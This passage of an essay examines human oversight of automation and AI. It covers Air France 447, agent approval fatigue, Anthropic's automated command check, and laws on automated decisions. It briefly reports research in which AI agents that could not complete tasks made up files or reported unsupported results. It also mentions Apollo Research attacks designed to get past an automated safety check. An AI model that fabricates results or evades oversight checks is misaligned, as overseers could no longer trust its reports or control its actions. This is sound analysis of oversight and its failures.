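Later research partly contradicts Bainbridge on which skills fade. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and others, in which pilots' manual skills largely survived automation but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do got worse. If so, Bainbridge worried too much about manual skills, but the skills that fade are the ones an overseer uses most.

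### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At ten past two the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand, in turbulence, at high altitude. The one at the controls overcorrected the aircraft's rolling and pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the aircraft was entering a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither pilot mentioned it. Less than four and a half minutes after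 the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

According to the BEA, the copilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. This is closer to never learning a skill than to losing it by relying on the autopilot, which is how people often explain the accident. In the simulator, crews knew which failure was coming, so they never learned how surprise would affect them.

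The cockpit also gave the crew misleading information. They received no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The computers also discarded the measurements behind the stall warning whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again, and on at least two occasions he seems to have responded by raising the nose.

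Other crews had met the same icing before. They often failed to apply the procedure and tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, but none strayed far from their flight path. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators concluded that the risk was under control. Their evidence that people could take over came only from cases where taking over badly did little harm.

An overseer has to know what the system can do as well as how to do the system's job. Skill alone would not have been enough in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. Software that neither the pilots nor the airlines knew about pushed the planes' noses down, and Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training.

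### Who takes the blame

After a crash, the easiest people to blame are those who last touched the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called their position the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a collision, and a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled protects the companies behind it. Flight 447 was one of her main examples.

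Airbus and Air France blamed the pilots, and in 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found that the companies had made mistakes, but not that those mistakes had provably caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), it held the companies wholly responsible, fined each the maximum of €225,000, and said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

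The verdict is compatible with the BEA's findings. The pilots' actions helped to cause the crash, and the companies had not prepared them to act better. It also suggests that courts can resist the pressure to use operators as a crumple zone, though here it took them 17 years. A radiologist who signs two hundred software reports a day is in a similar position to the copilots, because the signature identifies the radiologist as the person to sue, whether or not there was time to look at the scan.

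### Approving what an agent does

Most people who oversee AI agents are ordinary users, who don't train for emergencies as pilots do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to these users and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can read them and keeps stopping to ask for permission, so its user grows tired and approves requests without checking them. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so becomes worse at noticing mistakes just as the agent takes on longer tasks.

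Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Companies may treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well and use them in further training. If tired users approve any explanation that reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations, and users will check the next ones even less carefully. Nobody has shown that this is happening. Much of their other evidence concerns people who use AI rather than people who oversee it, including developers' own accounts of boredom and a study of brain activity in essay writers that Margondai and colleagues consider suggestive at most.

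There is better evidence on careless approval. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. Users approve 97 per cent of its requests to carry out an action. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the actions are safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they read some of what it sends them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

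Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through, each tester received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. An automated check, a separate program that decides whether to block an action, judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger. The other figures in the table are calculated from those.

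| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check had let through, so they added almost nothing as a second line of defence.

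Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The results still fit Bainbridge's point about attention. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Those who got through that many requests may have been the hastier ones, which would explain part of the drop. A drop within one session is a sign of fatigue, not lost skill. The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" covers both, but a break might cure fatigue, while lost skill takes months of practice to regain.

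Experienced users seem to oversee agents differently from new ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more when something seemed unusual. Watching for trouble may be a better use of a skilled person's attention than approving every step, but they have to be able to recognise it.

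### Checking and doing

Bainbridge assumes that people who cannot do a job cannot oversee it. This is true of taking over the job, but people can sometimes check work they could not have done. Anyone can test whether a combination opens a safe, though few people could have found the combination. Similarly, mathematicians who could never have found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 can trust the computer's check of it. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less skill than proving it.

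Both examples have an easy test that covers the whole answer, and the checker can use it without being able to produce the answer. Diagnosis, legal advice and hiring rarely have such a test. A biopsy can show that the software was wrong to call a spot malignant, but nobody does biopsies on patients whose scans it calls clear, and a missed cancer may take a year or more to become apparent. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done.

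A trainee lawyer can confirm in minutes that a case cited in a draft exists and that the judge said what the draft claims. It is much harder to tell whether the draft leaves out a better argument, and usually only someone who could have thought of that argument will notice. Similarly, a radiologist can check the areas software has marked on a lung scan, but also has to consider whether it missed something in the rest of the lung. People can often check work they couldn't have produced, but they usually can't notice what is missing unless they have the skill to do the work.

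Automatic tests seem to make computer code easier to check, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent's code was correct because it had passed its tests.

### When oversight can work

Checking a result has to take less work than producing it. If a radiologist takes three minutes to read a scan, and a hospital buys software to double the number of scans, the radiologist has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes as long as a reading, the radiologist can properly check only half the scans. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

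In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes each to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they learned where the AI tended to go wrong and looked there, or concentrated on borderline grades.

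The overseer also has to see errors while there is still time to act. An overseer who can only stop the system is still useful where stopping is safe. A loan officer who doubts a refusal can hold it overnight and ask a colleague, but nobody can pause an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. AI agents can hide failures more actively. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents that could not complete a task made up files or reported unsupported results.

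The overseer needs authority and practice as well. Faas and colleagues adopt four requirements from Sterz and others. Overseers must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for example), and want to do the job properly. Even a skilled reviewer will struggle with the last of these if they have a quota of approvals to meet. Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by using a simulator.

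### Institutions, samples and automatic checks

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable because a person is officially in charge. He wanted institutions to take more of the responsibility. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, then submit its case for public review. Later laws, such as the EU's AI Act in Article 14, still rely heavily on individual overseers.

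An institution can also see things that no individual reviewer can. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that scored job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of mostly male hires, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". A recruiter reading one two-star CV could hardly have detected this, but someone comparing thousands of scores could.

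Regular sampling is the simplest way to do this. Suppose software issues 10,000 scan reports a month, and radiologists re-read 300 of the scans, chosen at random, without seeing the software's findings. At three minutes a scan, this takes 15 hours. If they find no errors, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the software's reports are wrong, because an error rate of 1 per cent would produce a clean sample only about one time in twenty. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one scan in 10,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a month's sample. Sampling also does nothing for patients outside the sample whose reports are wrong, and there could be up to 100 of them a month.

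Planted errors can test people who oversee agents, as they can radiologists, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend them. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the planted errors are few and the reviewers learn afterwards which ones they were. But planted errors train people to find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and managers may be tempted to use the results to rank their staff.

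The other reply is to let AI check AI. Anthropic's automated check did far better than the testers and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. But in a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check, and it still missed 7 per cent of them after improvements. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A checker that resembles the agent may also share its blind spots, though this is less of a worry with a proof checker, which only applies fixed rules.

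Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm is broken, and the same question applies to these checkers. Anthropic answered it by testing its checker with dangerous commands, which required someone there who knew which commands were dangerous. Audits and automatic checks greatly reduce the number of skilled people an organisation needs, but it still needs some.

### Getting the skill back

An organisation may have to give up a system because the supplier closes, a court bans it or someone discovers a serious fault. Frimpong argues that managers wrongly treat this as a return to how things were. The experienced staff may have left, those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement, and the forms and procedures may still follow the system's categories.

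The evidence for the loss of skill is thin. Frimpong's best-documented case is the Dutch tax authority's use of a risk-scoring algorithm, which helped it to wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The consequences lasted for years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, but the records cover debt, broken families and slow compensation, and do not show whether officials had become worse at judging claims. Frimpong also admits that nobody outside Amazon knows how the star ratings affected its recruiters' judgement. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill after the software was removed, though it followed the same doctors throughout.

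Over a longer period, a hospital with thirty radiologists that moved to arrangement D might lose one to retirement each year and hire no replacements. If it had to withdraw the software after ten years, its twenty remaining radiologists would not have read scans routinely for a decade. They would have to do the work of thirty while regaining their own skill and teaching beginners, who need years to qualify. The hospital could normally recruit from elsewhere, but not if other hospitals had bought the same software and had to withdraw it too.

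Re-reading 300 scans a month would not keep thirty people in practice. If three people shared the work, each would get only five hours of unaided reading a month, but the hospital would still have somebody who could teach the others.

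## How laws separate supporting a decision from replacing it

Several laws give people extra rights when a machine decides something about them, but not when it only helps a person decide. Lawmakers have separated the two cases by looking at what the software is for, whether a person has the power to change its result, or whether a person actually reviewed the case. The same office's use of software can count as support under one test and as replacement under another.

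Suppose software recommends whether to accept or reject each of 1,000 applications. A trained employee with full authority to overrule it follows 990 of its recommendations, spending about five seconds on each case. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, she spent about 83 minutes on work that needed 83 hours. The five seconds are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than her 99% agreement with the software, because nobody can weigh an application in that time.

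### The right to a human decision in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions, for example where the person has given explicit consent.

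A law that covers only "solely" automated decisions seems easy to avoid by having a person click a button at the end. Regulators saw this problem early. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the view of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it.

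In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA treated the method as a trade secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Without the ruling, the lender could not explain the score because it does not know how the score is calculated, and the agency, which does know, would not have to explain it.

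This test covers the five-second reviewer, because the recommendation settles almost every case. It also puts the duty to explain on whoever made the scoring system, where the weighing of outcomes now often happens. It is less clear how the test applies to a careful colleague who reads every file for five minutes and also agrees with the software 990 times, because the pattern of results is the same and the Court did not specify what counts as "strongly".

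### Britain: meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify by regulation whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case.

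The same Act now allows an organisation to automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask. The stricter rule now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it removed people's right to meaningful human involvement in all other decisions.

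The ICO explained how it reads the new words in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

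The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about every person. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is the work of the people who designed the system, because they finished before any real case arrived. If a hospital re-reads only 300 of 10,000 scan reports, then on the ICO's reading the patients in the other 9,700 have had no human involvement. The guidance also recommends keeping a record of what the reviewer did. The guidance was a consultation draft, and according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the binding code of practice that will follow is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

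The five-second reviewer closely resembles a case the ICO has already judged in *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment. Software rates candidates red, amber or green. Although trained to review all the scores, the manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. If the manager had properly weighed the green candidates' answers, those decisions would not count as solely automated, even though the same person made them with the same software.

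Most employers in the recruitment report believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), notes that only about 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement. Another explanation, suggested by the recruitment report, is that many of these labels are wrong.

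Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The five-second reviewer had such an opportunity in each of 1,000 cases, so her decisions would not count as automated.

### California: replacing or substantially replacing

Companies that already use automated decision-making technology for decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs or health care must comply with California's rules on it by 1 January 2027. The rules require them to notify people in advance, explain the technology's logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

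California's rules cover technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Under the rules, a company substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". According to another law firm's summary, Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and weighs it with other information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

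The reviewer who takes five seconds meets the first and last of these conditions, since she has the training and the authority. She fails the middle one because she doesn't weigh the output against anything else. California's rules would therefore treat the software as replacing her judgement, but they would not do so for a colleague who read each file and then followed the software out of habit.

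An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, 2024) would have covered that colleague too, because it also applied to a score that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision, which is close to the test in the SCHUFA case. Dropping those words changed the legal question from how much the score mattered to what the reviewer did.

In the draft, too, whether something was a tool depended on the task as well as the object. It exempted calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, provided that they did not replace human decision-making or substantially facilitate it. The CPPA gave the example of a company that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss, which counts as automated decision-making.

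### The EU AI Act: what the system is for

The EU's AI Act, a law on AI products, works differently from the privacy laws, because it mostly classifies a system before anyone has used it. Annex III lists uses that count as "high-risk", such as selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and assessing students. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, provided that it meets one of four conditions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes them. In short, the system must be intended to:

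1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of something a person has already completed;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without being meant to "replace or influence" a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. prepare for an assessment.

The second and third conditions require the person to finish the work before the software is used. A program that checks a teacher's finished marks and points out that one essay got a much lower mark than similar ones could qualify, but one that proposes marks for the teacher to approve could not, at least under the third condition. This order also protects the person from anchoring on the software's answer.

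The exemption does not cover a listed system that profiles people. The same article always treats such a system as high-risk, and software that scores job applicants or borrowers nearly always profiles them. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports that the European Commission reads the exemption's conditions narrowly and does not apply them to one part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision. The Commission applies the same reading to AI agents. A company therefore cannot divide a hiring agent into ten "preparatory" programs and claim an exemption for each one. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, according to the recitals of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

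"Intended" refers to what the company providing the system intends, not what its users intend. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the intended purpose on the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the rest of the marketing promotes those uses. A general-purpose system presented as suitable for almost anything also counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

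So the five-second reviewer does not change the classification. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports the Commission's reasoning that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a company made the system. Hiring software stays high-risk however carefully staff use it. A company cannot escape the rules by hiring someone to click "approve", which is an advantage over the privacy laws. A disadvantage is that the classification does not show when an exempt system has started to make the decisions in practice. For example, a busy office may use a ranking that was sold as preparation as its final list.

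### Article 14 and the power to intervene

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

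These duties mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. The five-second reviewer has a reject button and has finished her training, so the provider has probably done its part. A regulator would have a better case against her employer, especially if she has to clear 1,000 files before lunch, because it is hard to argue that she then has the necessary support. The case is weaker if she works fast by choice. The Act requires a person to actually check the output in only one situation, which is when software identifies someone remotely from their face or another bodily feature. At least two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

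The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though special rules apply to public authorities. An employer that buys hiring software in 2027 may therefore use it for years without having to meet these duties.

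### Advice to doctors

American regulation of medical software depends on both the software's purpose and whether a doctor could check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 statute excludes some software that only supports clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as test results and published guidelines, and offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not "rely primarily" on it.

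All scan-reading software is a device because it analyses images, even if it only draws a box around a spot. The test matters more for a program that recommends an antibiotic. A doctor can check the reasoning if the program shows the suspected infection, the laboratory results it used and the guideline it followed, but not if it shows only the name of a drug. MYCIN could cite the rules behind its advice, so it would have done quite well on this test.

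The FDA's nonbinding guidance adds that the doctor needs time as well as information. Software for urgent decisions usually fails this requirement, because nobody has time to work through the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. The FDA loosened the guidance somewhat in January 2026. It now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software merely for giving a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

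The antibiotic program does not become a device because a doctor accepts 99 per cent of its advice in five seconds each. The test is whether she can review the basis for the advice, whether or not she does. This is deliberate, because the FDA regulates products and mostly leaves the conduct of doctors to state medical boards and the courts. But the statute is based on the assumption that people who can check advice will not rely primarily on it, and the experiments with radiologists and chatbots do little to support that.

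### Refusals and renewals

California applies a stricter rule to health insurers. SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, covers software that insurers use to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

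If a law requires reviewers to consider a patient's medical history before refusing a request, a reviewer who refuses one after five seconds breaks it, because she cannot have considered the history in that time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine care.

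SB 1120 does not stop software from approving a treatment. The legislature evidently thought a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong approval, and doctors make a similar comparison when deciding on a biopsy. An insurer could let software approve 900 of 1,000 requests and have doctors read the other 100, which would take them a little over eight hours at five minutes each.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's review. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder, among others. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone, and the software was to pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

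Here the state relies on the software's record instead of a person's attention to each case. If all 250 renewals in a class were correct, the state could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.2 per cent of renewals in that class would be wrong. That is reassuring for a blood pressure tablet the patient already takes, but it is little evidence about rare and dangerous errors. The result also depends on how carefully the doctors check. If they spend five seconds on each renewal and accept nearly everything, the trial measures their habits and gives the state almost no information about the software.

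### Which rules catch the reviewer

In the table, a rule "catches" the five-second reviewer if it treats her decisions as the machine's or makes them unlawful.

| Rule | What it tests | Does it catch her? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | how much weight the score carries | yes | in force |
| Britain's 2025 Act | actual review of each case | yes, on the ICO's draft reading | in force since February 2026 |
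| The same Act, for the intelligence services | the power to change the result | no | in force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | actual review, with knowledge and authority | yes | duties start by 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | the system's intended purpose | no, she makes no difference | duties start 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | the power and ability to intervene | no, but it may catch her employer | duties start 2 December 2027 |
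| FDA guidance | purpose, and whether a clinician could review the basis | no | revised January 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | actual review by a licensed professional | yes, when she refuses treatment | in force since January 2025 |
| Utah's pilot | the software's record | there is no reviewer to catch | announced January 2026 |

Rules that look at how a person handled a particular case are the hardest to enforce. A regulator can read an instruction manual or check that a reject button exists, but a rejected job applicant cannot know whether a person spent five minutes or five seconds on the file. Only the employer's records could show it, and time records easily become unreliable, for instance when a reviewer leaves each file open while answering email. Driving law and copyright law also have tests of who did the work, but there is usually more evidence in those cases, such as a car's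 data or a photographer's earlier versions.

A rule that requires actual review does not measure the quality of that review. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on every file and accepts most of the software's mistakes still complies with all of these laws.

### Do the rules invite token review?

The main criticism of these laws is that they reward the appearance of human judgement. The National Law Review explains that a company in California can use the technology and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" as long as there is enough human involvement. Staff could spend 83 hours reading or just 83 minutes clicking, and an outsider would see no difference. The law may therefore create jobs, like that of the five-second reviewer, whose only purpose is to keep a system outside the law.

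Margondai and colleagues argue that requiring a human in the loop without specifying the person's ability, information, time and incentives "regulates the appearance of control". They cite a paper by Fink that applies Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies to Article 14. They would prefer regulators to set measurable standards for the person and the system together, such as the share of errors that reviewers catch. That would be a better test than timing reviews, since it would also identify reviewers who work slowly but still defer to the machine. It would need cases with known answers, which are easier to find for tumours than for job applicants.

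Defenders of the rules reply that the alternative is usually no review at all. A glance can catch obvious errors, such as an application that the scanner turned into a blank page. If all ten of the five-second reviewer's corrections were of this kind, then 83 minutes of work got ten people a fair hearing without their having to know that anything had gone wrong. The same time would have allowed about 16 full readings, but if readings happen only on request, they will go to the people confident enough to complain.

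This is a good reason to glance at the files, but not to exempt the employer from the rules on automated decisions. An employer that passes her work off as human decision-making does not have to tell applicants about the software, explain how to contest a result, or offer a proper reading to anyone who asks. The 990 people whose recommendations she accepted lose those rights because she looked at each file for five seconds. An employer could keep the quick check and still treat the decisions as automated. The ICO similarly says British employers must either make the human involvement real for every candidate or apply the safeguards.

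SB 1120 reserves careful review for refusals, so real human involvement takes much less work where most requests are approved. An insurer that approves nine requests in ten has to review only one in ten carefully. The same rule would save an employer almost no work, because a vacancy with 1,000 applicants produces 999 refusals.

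## Designing AI so that people keep the skill and the decision

A law can put a person in charge of every case, but how well that person does the job depends a good deal on the software they use. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treated human control and automation as separate quantities. A device can be high or low in each, which gives four kinds of device. Designers often assume that more automation means less human control, and Shneiderman blamed this on scales such as the ten levels of automation and the six levels for self-driving cars, which put the two at opposite ends of one line.

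| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Much human control | piano, bicycle | surgical robot, camera |
| Little human control | clock, mousetrap | airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman thinks that designers of tools for complex work should usually aim for a lot of both automation and human control. He accepts exceptions, since an airbag has to act before anyone could decide, and a pianist wants to do the playing. He also warns against too much of either. The Boeing 737 MAX had too much automation, including software its pilots had never heard of. A car that a drunk driver can start gives the driver too much control, and one remedy he mentions is an ignition lock that tests the driver's breath.

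### Two ways to land an aircraft

A head-up display combines the readings of several instruments into a single symbol, the flight-path vector, which shows the pilot where the aircraft is going. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots used the display than when an automatic system landed the plane. Airlines do not choose between the two at random, so differences in weather, runways or aircraft could explain some of the gap. Whatever explains the gap, pilots who use the display keep practising the hardest parts of the flight, because they use it mainly for take-offs, approaches and landings in poor visibility.

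The example supports a narrower claim than Shneiderman's. Autor and Manyika point out that the display offers less automation than the automatic system. It combines the readings and leaves the flying to the pilot. Automation and human control can both be high in a landing because they apply to different steps, but on any one step more of one means less of the other, since either the pilot or the computer is moving the controls. Similarly, a phone camera sets the exposure while its owner chooses when to take the picture, and an owner who wants to set the exposure has to turn off the automatic setting.

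People can control a tool without learning the skill involved. A phone's owner decides what every picture shows but may never learn what exposure is. Designers therefore have to ask who makes the decision at each step and who gets the practice. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates Shneiderman's framework, likewise includes "where human learning matters most" in the context a designer has to consider.

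### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Software can hide its answer until the person has given their own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they can accept an answer. It prevents the anchoring that misled radiologists reading mammograms, and it shows people which cases need more attention. In the earlier example, the software is right about 90 per cent of scans and the radiologist about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 scans, both are right 72 times and both are wrong twice. When they agree, they are therefore right about 97 per cent of the time, and the radiologist can concentrate on the 26 scans where they disagree. If she sees the software's answer first, her agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because she may only be repeating it.

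But she has to read every scan in full, so the software saves her no reading time. Delaying help can also hurt learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with incentives to do well. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after reading on their own. The students who had to read first scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those with the tutor throughout. The 190researchblog summary *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* links the result to bursts of prompting once the tutor became available.

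A student who gets stuck needs an explanation right then, and an hour later may have forgotten what the difficulty was. A radiologist reading a scan is seldom in that position. This is a reason for an AI to withhold the answer until the person has tried, but to keep other help available.

### Hints instead of solutions

The best-known test of this design took place at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand maths pupils into three groups for practice sessions covering about 15 per cent of the year's curriculum. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but included material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). The control group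 used textbooks.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports in its abstract that GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. A pupil who would have scored 30 out of 100 without AI would therefore have scored about 44 with GPT Base and 68 with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than pupils who had never had it, equivalent to about 50 marks instead of 60. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

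GPT Tutor's pupils more than doubled their practice scores but did not do much better in the exam. Its hints protected them from harm without teaching them much more than the textbook did. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both systems very successful.

The trial also cannot show that the hints caused GPT Tutor's advantage, because the two systems differed in more than the hints. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base sometimes gave flawed answers, which pupils copied without understanding, while GPT Tutor had the teachers' input. Some of GPT Tutor's advantage may have come from being right more often. The hints probably mattered too. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who asked mostly for hints later did about as well alone as people who had never had AI.

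A tutor's choice of the next problem may matter as much as how it explains the current one. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a study of nearly 800 Taiwanese students learning to program, all with a tutor that withheld answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems. The others got problems that software chose to suit their progress, and they did better in the final exam. The software could choose a problem that exposed a gap the student had not noticed and so could not have asked about.

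### Criticising a draft instead of writing it

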